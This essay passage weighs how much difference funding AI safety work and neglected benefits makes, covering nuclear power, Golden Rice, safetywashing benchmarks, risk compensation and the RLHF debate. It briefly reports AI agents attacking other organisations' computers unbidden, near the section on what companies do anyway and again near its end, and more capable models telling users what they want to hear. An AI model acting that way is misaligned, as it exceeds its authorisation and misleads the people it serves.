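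American regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. Peter Lang estimated in 2017 that if costs had kept falling and construction had kept accelerating as they did before the 1970s, nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide by 2015, mainly by replacing coal. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated that the reactors people did build prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009.

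Lang's figure is an upper limit. It relies on early trends continuing for more than forty years, until nuclear power cost a tenth of what it does now. Few industries have sustained such a decline. Arnulf Grubler found that reactors became more expensive even in France, where the state strongly supported them and built many with similar designs. Fear and regulation therefore probably explain only part of what went wrong.

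The evidence from Germany is better, because its government decided to close reactors that were already running. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In 2019 they estimated that the closures cost about $12 billion a year, mostly from about 1,100 extra deaths a year due to air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion. Even the lower figure is large, but someone who thinks a serious accident is much more likely than the researchers do could still consider the closures worthwhile.

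Fear aside, the market also undervalued nuclear power because people who live downwind of a coal plant don't pay an electricity company for the illnesses it prevents by building a reactor instead. If coal plants had been charged for the harm their smoke does, nuclear power would have been easier to finance, even under strict regulation.

### Golden rice

In 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues announced that they had engineered rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds young children and makes them more likely to die of infections. The inventors and Syngenta, a company that helped develop the rice, agreed to let farmers earning less than $10,000 a year grow it without paying for a licence. The Philippines did not approve it for commercial growing until 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024.

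Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. They blamed the delay on opponents of genetically modified crops. They also calculated that the government's decision to wait made sense only if officials thought approving the rice would cost at least $199 million a year.

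This estimate assumes the rice was ready in the early 2000s, which is doubtful. The first version made little beta-carotene, and a much better one came only in 2005. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued that breeders were still struggling to get good yields many years later, and that this delayed the rice more than campaigners did. The number of deaths is also uncertain. Earlier trials suggested that vitamin A supplements cut deaths among young children by about a quarter, but a trial of about a million children in India, published in 2013, found a fall of only about 4%, which could have been chance. Some children could also have received the vitamin more cheaply in capsules.

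The cause of the delay matters to a funder as much as the harm it did. If the main problem was low yields, the money should have gone to plant breeders. If it was campaigners and courts, even better rice would have stayed in the laboratory, and the money should have gone to persuasion and legal work.

### Slow adoption of AI

Amodei suggests that AI could also help with slow institutions, for instance by improving clinical trials. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, a reply to his essay, doubts that intelligence is what these institutions lack. For decades, people have had creative ideas for reforming American health care but not the political will to carry them out. If AI could design a different drug for each patient, the regulator would need a new way to approve drugs, because a drug meant for one person can't go through an ordinary trial. The article also warns that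 badly designed rules would delay the benefits from law-abiding companies, while criminals would ignore the rules.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a more general theory of why adoption is slow. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of a method, its development into products and its spread through society. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and useful products, and expects the effects of AI to unfold over decades. He told O'Reilly that adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new ways of doing business, so it need not speed up when the technology improves faster. He wants governments to encourage adoption and make society more resilient to harm.

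If he is right, work on adoption could do more good than work on better models. Suppose hospitals take twenty years to adopt a new way of detecting cancer. A programme that cuts this to fifteen years gives patients five more years of the benefit, whereas inventing the method a year sooner gives them one. Companies that sell AI want hospitals to adopt it, but each would rather help hospitals buy its own product than pay for reforms that help its rivals equally.

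*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor draw too much from slow adoption. AI's effects may be gradual at first, but it doesn't follow that AI will resemble earlier technologies. The criticism is fair, since an AI system that could do most of an organisation's work might let new organisations replace slow ones, without waiting for the slow ones to change. But new organisations would still need permission to sell a drug or run a power station, so Narayanan's view seems safer in such fields.

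Removing obstacles to adoption can also remove protection. Trials can keep a good drug from patients for three years, but they can also stop a harmful one from ever reaching them. Anyone who promotes benefits by changing the rules therefore has to estimate the harm the rules prevent as well as the benefits they delay. Developing a cheaper vaccine seldom raises this problem.

### Making a surviving future better

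Patients, electricity users and rice farmers are alive now and can at least ask for what they need. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the largest benefits are ones that hardly anybody asks for. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) treats the expected value of the long-term future as the product of two factors, so raising either would improve it. *Surviving* is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that would leave the future worth almost nothing. *Flourishing* is how good the future will be if humanity survives, as a share of the best future it could feasibly reach.

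Suppose Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, which is close to what MacAskill believes. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Bringing Flourishing up to 100% would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

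These numbers depend on his claim that humanity, if it survives, will probably waste most of its potential. He and Fin Moorhouse compare the best futures to a remote island that a ship is trying to reach. If the island is small, the crew will probably miss it unless they navigate well. People could cure every disease and end poverty and still fall far short of what was possible, for instance by treating conscious AI systems badly.

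MacAskill then argues that neglectedness can favor work on Flourishing, contrary to the usual conclusion. People have selfish as well as moral reasons to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them and their families, but hardly anyone alive would personally lose much if the distant future were merely good rather than wonderful. So we should expect the world to do more about survival without prompting, and at least some work on Flourishing to be more neglected. He also thinks that people who already care about the long-term future neglect Flourishing.

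He considers tractability the strongest argument against his view. Because he is unsure what anyone can do to improve Flourishing, he claims only that it is "in the same ballpark" of priority as Surviving.

Someone who thinks a good future is easy to reach can reject his starting figures. If Flourishing is already 90%, removing the risk of catastrophe gains 18 percentage points, while perfecting the future gains only eight. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this is possible, either because many different futures are nearly as good as the best or because later generations will work out what is best and aim for it. The disagreement is as much about moral philosophy as about facts, and nobody will settle it soon.

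The size of the whole problem is also a poor guide to the value of the next unit of effort. With MacAskill's numbers, one percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as one of Surviving. But a one-point gain would increase expected Flourishing by a tenth and Surviving by only an eightieth. If effort improved both by the same proportion, say 1%, the two gains would be equally valuable, as in Ord's comparison of an enhancement with a better chance of survival.

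If Surviving is 99% and Flourishing is 1%, the ratio rises from 36 to 9,801. MacAskill suggests that even a modest probability of such extreme numbers should raise one's estimate of how much more is at stake in Flourishing. Averaging the ratios, however, overstates the increase. Suppose the extreme numbers and his original ones are equally likely, and the best feasible future is equally good in both cases. The two ratios average about 4,900. But perfecting the future gains 85 points on average and removing the risk gains one, so Flourishing has about 85 times as much at stake. The extreme case adds little because removing the risk gains almost nothing in it, and perfecting the future can never gain more than 100 points.

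His better argument comes from Philip Trammell. A world that only just avoids a catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, so the future that safety work saves may be worse than average. If such a world would reach only 5% of its potential instead of 10%, removing the risk is worth half as much.

Selfish motives have also done less for survival than MacAskill's argument might suggest. By Charles Jones's estimates, even people who ignore future generations should want far more spent on AI safety than is spent now. Flourishing may be even more neglected, but perhaps with good reason, since nobody knows how to improve it. MacAskill notes that many people who tried to prevent astronomical amounts of future suffering have concluded that they are "clueless" about what would help.

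Work on Flourishing faces the same challenge as Ord's enhancements, because later people might have made the improvements anyway. MacAskill thinks some arrangements could soon become very hard to change, because AI may give whoever is in charge much greater control over the future. He therefore recommends preventing anyone from using AI to seize power, settling the rules for outer space and deciding what rights digital minds should have. Most people would call preventing an AI-backed dictatorship risk reduction, and MacAskill would even slow the period in which AI rapidly improves itself. His argument gives much less support to ordinary benefit promotion, such as developing a cancer drug sooner.

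### Finding benefits that the market will miss

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, looks for neglected benefits much closer to the present. Its collection *The Launch Sequence* proposes AI projects in science and security. It starts from the concern that commercial incentives may not produce AI's benefits by default or quickly enough, and that industry has too little reason to deal with some of the risks. In the introduction, *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang write that AI "doesn't automatically solve the most important problems first". They want the United States to speed up both beneficial and defensive technologies.

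*16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security* (alejoacelas, 2025) lists the 16 proposals in the collection when it came out in August 2025. In one of them, Simon Grimm explains how to gather the genetic data that AI would need to detect new disease outbreaks reliably. Everyone would gain from an early warning, including people who hadn't paid for it, so a company would find it hard to sell. Like Bostrom's vaccines, an early warning is both a benefit and a defence.

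In a later call for ideas, the Institute for Progress required applicants to explain why market forces would not solve their problem fast enough. This is a good rule, but applicants have a financial incentive to say that the market has failed, so a funder should also ask companies whether they have considered the project and, if they turned it down, why.

The vaccine, the reactors and the rice suggest that work on a benefit is likely to have a high counterfactual impact if its users can't pay, its developers can't capture enough of the gains, or institutions block its adoption. In the earlier formula for a new treatment, each of these raises *q*, the chance that the benefit would never come, or *d*, how much sooner extra effort could bring it.

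| Benefit | Users can't pay | Developer can't capture enough | Institutions block adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster coding assistant | No | No | No |
| A public scientific dataset | No | Yes | No |
| A vaccine for a disease of the poor | Yes | Yes | Seldom |
| Nuclear power in place of coal | No | Partly | Yes |
| Golden rice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each obstacle needs a different remedy. Donors can pay for vaccines that patients can't afford and pay researchers to give away data that nobody could sell, as the OpenAI Foundation is doing with its grants for public datasets. Neither remedy helps much when the obstacle is a decision by a regulator or a court.

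A benefit that faces several obstacles is more likely to stay undeveloped than one that faces a single obstacle, but it is not necessarily a better choice, because removing one obstacle may achieve nothing while the others remain. Golden rice had free licences for poor farmers from early on, but after more than twenty years almost nobody was eating it. The pneumococcal vaccine mainly needed buyers, and it reached poor countries within about four years of donors promising to buy it.

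## How much difference safety work makes

A donor achieves little by funding something that companies would have funded anyway, whether it is a faster coding assistant or a safeguard. Safety work can also do harm, for example by making a dangerous technology easier to sell. An estimate of its leverage therefore starts with the reduction in risk that the work would achieve if nobody else did anything similar, then subtracts the reduction that others would have achieved anyway and any harm the work does.

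Suppose a research project would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, or 10 in 100,000.

1. Other people would have achieved 60% of this without the project, which leaves 4 in 100,000.
2. The project also makes the technology easier to deploy, so companies deploy it sooner, when they are less prepared. This adds 2 in 100,000 to the risk.
3. The net reduction is 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the original figure.

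The table shows the net reduction, per 100,000, under other assumptions.

| Share others would have achieved | No added risk | Adds 2 in 100,000 | Adds 4 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 80% | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The benefit in the example disappears if others would have achieved 80% instead of 60%, and few people could tell which of these figures is right.

The second deduction can grow very quickly. In Bostrom's example, the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year while people wait. It therefore falls by about 2 percentage points in the first year, or 5.5 in 100,000 each day. A project that brought deployment forward by nine hours would add 2 in 100,000, and one that brought it forward by a day would do more harm than good. But hurrying adds no risk if people would have learned nothing useful in the extra time. (Cures that arrive sooner are a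 separate benefit, which these figures leave out.)

The first deduction can be too large, because people who would have done the same work are now free to do something else. If they move to safety work that is half as useful, they add back 3 in 100,000, and the net reduction in the example rises from 2 to 5 in 100,000. The deduction also shouldn't include work that others would have finished only after the danger arrived.

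### What companies would do anyway

Customers push companies to protect users but not outsiders. The threat of lawsuits gives companies some reason to protect outsiders too, but a lawsuit can't recover more than a company owns. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $20 trillion of harm, it could pay for at most a twentieth of the harm.

Developers may do too little safety work even when a disaster would hurt them as much as anyone. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. Each can make its version safer by giving up some performance, and a disaster would be equally bad for both. In the basic model, only the winner's care affects the risk. In another version, the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance through its own tests. If each state's care then counts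 for half, each values a rival's safe victory at a tenth of its own, and neither knows its own capability, both choose up to 45% less safety than in the basic model, because part of the benefit of being careful goes to the rival.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this kind of underinvestment as well known and tries to measure its causes. It separates the effect of the danger that each AI company creates for others from the effects of impatience and the contest.

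The first deduction should therefore be large for work that makes a chatbot more accurate, and much smaller for work that protects people who never use it. Companies sometimes do more than their customers require, as in the pauses of 2026, but OpenAI's pause came after its agents had attacked other organisations.

### Safety scores that rise by themselves

Some safety improvements come with every better model, even if nobody works on them. To find these, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether models' scores on standard safety tests rise with their general ability.

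They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined the tests using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the one scale along which the models differ most. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, 0% means the rankings are unrelated, and −100% means the order is reversed.

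The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test that correlates this strongly with capability may be measuring much the same thing. The researchers counted correlations below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
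| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the paper, reports that about half the safety tests examined correlated highly with capability. A more capable model knows more about ethics but does not necessarily behave better. The more capable models were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so ordinary progress made models worse on this measure.

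The choice of measure can matter as much as the property being measured. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Neither is overconfident. But the Brier score, a common measure of how well a forecaster judges its own certainty, gives the first an error of 0.24 and the second an error of 0.09, because the second is more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that isolates misplaced confidence had a correlation of only 20%.

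*Safetywashing* means presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. For a funder, a high correlation between scores on a safety test and general capability suggests that companies will probably produce the improvement anyway by building better models. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the companies that train the largest models may also do the most safety work, which would produce the same correlation. A low correlation doesn't prove that work is neglected either. Several tests of bias had low correlations, but companies still have a commercial reason to avoid selling a bigoted chatbot.

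The chat models in that study are now far behind the best. Wang, Han and Shang (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety tests for AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found no detectable relation between scores on the three most widely run tests and how well a model completed tasks. This suggests that the tests measure something other than competence at the job. But the tests ranked the same 18 models differently, so a developer that reports only one score could choose the most flattering. With data on only seven models, two of the tests had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Correlations based on a few models are fragile, including, to some extent, those based on the 26 models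 of 2024.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 tests and found that tests of the same capability usually ranked models in a similar order, but tests with the same safety label (refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content) often didn't. One label may cover several different properties, so the study doesn't conclude that the safety tests are badly made.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents' failures, also gives more direct evidence that safety work adds something. It reports that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than would be expected from general improvement. Work like this deserves a smaller first deduction than work whose results a larger model would match.

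Even a real improvement in a safety score may not mean less danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may be judged less safe than GPT-2, a much older model, because GPT-5 is capable enough to help design a weapon. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests can do more harm than one that refuses 90% when only the first is capable of carrying them out. To estimate a reduction in risk, a funder therefore has to consider how much harm the remaining 1% could cause.

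### When safety makes developers bolder

Drivers who feel safer in a seat belt may drive faster. This is called *risk compensation*, and it usually removes only part of a safety measure's benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe to explain why competition could make risk compensation worse in AI. A technique that makes every system safer also makes powerful systems less risky to release, so a company that fears its rivals may offset the extra safety by releasing a more powerful system.

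The benefit of safety work can disappear and then return. For example, a company can release a cautious version of a system or a bolder, more powerful one. It prefers the bold version but won't accept a risk above 4%.

| Cut in the risk of both versions | Risk of cautious version | Risk of bold version | What the company releases | Risk it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | Cautious | 2% |
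| 50% | 1% | 5% | Cautious | 1% |
| 70% | 0.6% | 3% | Bold | 3% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 1% | Bold | 1% |

Suppose a cautious company would release a version of a technology with a 2% risk instead of a bolder version with a 10% risk. If safety research cuts the bolder version's risk by 70% and the company switches to it, the risk rises from 2% to 3%. With a 90% cut, the same switch lowers the risk to 1%. A reckless company that would have released the bold version anyway has no bolder version to switch to, so any improvement makes it safer. Safety research may therefore achieve most with the least careful developers, provided they use it.

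*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, reaches a similar conclusion about states. If competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those technologies safer. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes it, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's 2026 model of two firms is consistent with this, because the firms can keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high.

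A rise in risk is much less likely than a smaller benefit. Modeling Cooperation calls a rise highly unlikely in practice, because risk rises in its model only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and the winner is decided in a particular way. In the example above, the risk rises because the company has only two versions and the bold one is five times as dangerous. If there were many versions in between, the company could choose a slightly more powerful one and keep the risk the same.

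Evidence from other fields is mixed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises James Hedlund's 2000 review, which found that whether people compensate for a safety measure depends on whether they notice it, how much they think it protects them, whether they want to change their behaviour and whether they can. AI developers seem likely to meet all four conditions when a safety technique is built into their own models. They have less reason to change their behaviour when a distant country improves its detection of new diseases. A funder worried about risk compensation might therefore prefer protection that works outside the AI companies.

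A different worry is that only careful companies will use safety research. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that without regulation, each new safeguard slows the careful companies while reckless ones ignore it and take the lead. The post recommends spending more on policy, so that every company has to meet the same standard.

This is a reasonable concern about research that shows companies need more checks, but it doesn't apply to research that makes existing checks cheaper. The extra cost of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one is sometimes called a *safety tax*, and lowering it helps careful companies keep up. The post says its weakest premise may be that careful companies develop AI more slowly, and points out that the leading companies had similar capabilities despite different approaches to safety.

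### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known argument about safety work speeding up AI is over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the original model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Safety researchers saw RLHF as a way to make AI do what people want, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

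Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) between 2017 and 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his reasons for doing this work and responded to the claim that the research had done more harm than good. In the discussion of his post, a critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

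If companies spend $500 billion a year on AI and progress is proportional to spending, $10 billion brings AI forward by about a week. In Bostrom's example, a week adds about 4 in 10,000 to the risk. But companies were spending much less on AI when ChatGPT came out in 2022. If they were spending $50 billion a year, the same $10 billion would have brought AI forward by about ten weeks and added about 4 in 1,000 to the risk. On these assumptions, RLHF research was worthwhile only if it reduced the risk by more than that.

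Defenders reply that the method mattered less than the critic thinks, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. They also say others would have developed it. According to a comment on the same post, John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was already focused on reinforcement learning and would obviously have done this or something equally good.

This reply is plausible, since RLHF made the product better and companies had good reason to look for something like it. But it lowers the estimate of both the good and the harm the research did. If there was a 90% chance that somebody else would have developed RLHF at the same time, Christiano and his colleagues deserve about a tenth of the blame for speeding up AI and a tenth of the credit for making it safer.

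The balance could still be positive if others were less likely to produce the safety benefits than the harms. A company would have taught its chatbot to be helpful without any encouragement, but it might not have studied how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. Suppose the research added 4 in 10,000 to the risk and removed 3 in 10,000, and so seems harmful overall. If others would have caused 90% of the harm anyway but produced only half of the benefit, the research itself added 0.4 in 10,000 and removed 1.5, a net reduction of 1.1. Nobody has good estimates of these shares, so the dispute remains open. The argument is still a reason to be wary of safety projects whose results would also make a popular product.

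### Whether safety advocates intensified the race

Some people in the field fear that early safety advocates did more damage by talking about AI than by researching it. By warning about the technology, they showed ambitious people how powerful it could be. They are also said to have introduced some of the founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, and to have encouraged the creation of OpenAI. Amodei concedes that a safety-minded leader speeds up the field, which gives this fear some support.

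The atomic bomb is a precedent. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. He later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite his remark as evidence that uncertainty about Germany's progress led the United States to put development before safety.

Their model suggests one way that helping to create a second strong competitor can be dangerous. Each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit, so capability and safety share a scale. In one case, the better performer always wins, both sides know each other's capability, and each values a rival's safe victory at a tenth of its own. A leader with a capability lead of 0.45 then accepts a 50% risk of disaster, and if the lead shrinks to 0.09, it accepts 90%. These figures are far too high to take literally, but they show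 how a close rival can make it harder for the leader to be careful and still win. The effect is weaker when luck plays a larger part in who wins.

Other research suggests that a close race can be safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a capable competitor that is somewhat behind and hates its rival will gamble on a risky technology, and the shared risk falls if that competitor catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar behaviour in a short game, although the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance. The players also risked only their own payoffs, while an AI company risks other people's lives.

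The charge that the advocates sped up development is therefore stronger than the charge that they added competitors. Even then, they are responsible only for the time they saved, because the commercial rewards would probably have led somebody else to found similar companies, though perhaps years later. A few years could have made a large difference to the risk.

Harm that advocates did in the past doesn't reduce what the next safety project can achieve. If hundreds of billions of dollars are already going into AI, one more warning about its power will hardly attract more investors. But warning about a less familiar danger can still draw people to it. Someone who publicises a new way to make a biological weapon, to raise money for defences, may give the idea to people who would never have thought of it.

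### How far ahead people can steer

Work on a future danger has no effect if people expect the wrong danger. Karnofsky admits in Cold Takes that he and others have found hardly any clear cases of people foreseeing a development more than 10 to 20 years away and successfully changing how it went. He says attempts to steer by a grand vision have a worse record, and his main example is communism.

One candidate he mentions is the protection of the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed to limit the gases. The treaty was very successful, and much of the damage it prevented would have come decades later. But the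 gases were already in use in 1974, so the warning didn't depend on predicting an invention.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, 12 years before the first atomic bomb, and assigned his patent on it to the British navy to keep it secret. In 1939 he asked other physicists to stop publishing their results, but a team in Paris published anyway. American scientists began to conceal their work around 1940. Szilard also helped write Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. He foresaw the weapon, but he couldn't foresee that Germany would fail to build it, and his efforts helped bring about an American bomb.

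These two cases suggest that people steer a technology best when the danger is specific and they can identify its cause. The ozone treaty had to control a small group of chemicals, whereas Szilard had to guess what several governments would do.

Karnofsky is optimistic despite the record. He thinks AI and climate change are easier to see coming than past developments were, and that people now make more rigorous forecasts. He also thinks steering became neglected just as it became more practical. Better forecasting methods are encouraging, but no one can know how well they predict events decades away until those decades have passed.

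The poor record matters less for AI than it did ten years ago. AI agents have already broken into computers that nobody told them to attack, so researchers who try to prevent this don't need a 20-year forecast. The record still matters for dangers that depend on systems nobody has built. If there is only a one-in-four chance that such a danger will take the form researchers expect, and their work would lower the risk by 4 in 10,000 in that case, the calculation should start with a reduction of 1 in 10,000.

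### When to do the work

If people see a danger more clearly as it approaches, they might do better to wait to work on it. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) calls the difficulty of seeing far ahead "nearsightedness" and weighs it against four reasons to start early.

Safety work can make more difference when it starts early, for four reasons. A field is easier to redirect before people have built careers and institutions around one approach (course setting). People who start early can learn skills or build tools that make later work better (self-improvement), and they can bring in more people (growth). When each step of the work depends on the one before (serial depth), adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

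Training new researchers is worth more when more time is left before the danger arrives. Suppose a researcher can spend a year either on direct work or on training two people who will each work at half her rate. If the danger is ten years away, the two will together do as much work as she would in nine years, in exchange for the one year she spent training them. If it is two years away, they will do as much as she would in one year, which only makes up for the year she spent training them.

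Ord therefore recommended putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, which ended in 2024. By his reasoning, direct work now makes more sense for dangers from AI that may arrive within a few years, except where AI systems can learn to do safety research quickly. Training people and choosing a direction still make more sense when the dangers are decades away.

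RLHF also shows the disadvantage of starting too early. The defender who thought others would have developed it anyway also said that most of the follow-up research had not worked very well with GPT-3. Researchers with a better model would have had better results.

### Choosing projects by what should come first

Funders can apply these estimates when choosing projects by using Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which considers how a project changes the order in which technologies arrive. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains that the order matters because how dangerous an invention is depends partly on what people already have when it appears. A deadly virus is less of a threat to a population that is already immune, and long-range nuclear missiles would have been a different threat if an effective missile shield had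 come first.

Suppose a tool for designing dangerous viruses will arrive in 2030 and good enough outbreak detection will arrive in 2033. In the three years between them, the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year. A funder is considering whether to fund a public collection of genetic data that would help detect outbreaks.

1. Estimate how much sooner the protection would arrive. The data would bring it forward by six months.
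2. Subtract what others would have done. Governments would have achieved two of those months anyway, leaving four.
3. Subtract any help to the dangerous technology. The data would also bring the design tool forward by one month, leaving three.
4. Multiply by the risk. Three months at 0.1% a year is a reduction of 2.5 in 10,000.
5. Compare this with what the same money would achieve on other projects.

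The funder might reduce the third step by giving the data only to trusted researchers. Delaying the design tool by three months would do as much good as the whole project, so the method applies to restraint as well as to research. Speeding up detection would not reduce this danger if detection were going to arrive before 2030 anyway. When the danger comes from a single event, such as switching on a new kind of AI system, the funder should instead estimate how much the project raises the chance that the protection is ready in time.

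*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recommends differential technological development because it should reduce total risk whether AI as a whole arrives sooner or later. A funder can therefore use this method without deciding which timing is better.

The hardest part is telling which technologies are protective. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that one can never "separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought most first guesses about the effects of technology were wrong, and trusted a long series of small, correct decisions instead. This is a strong objection to sorting all of science into safe and dangerous branches decades in advance, but a much weaker one to a decision about one dataset, because the funder can reverse that decision if the data turn out to help the wrong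 people.

Some dangers may also have no defence. Nielsen notes that if somebody found a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, the only protection would probably be to suppress the research that led to it. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he thinks self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop are a plausible danger. For dangers like these, a funder could look for ways to delay the technology or prevent it from being built.
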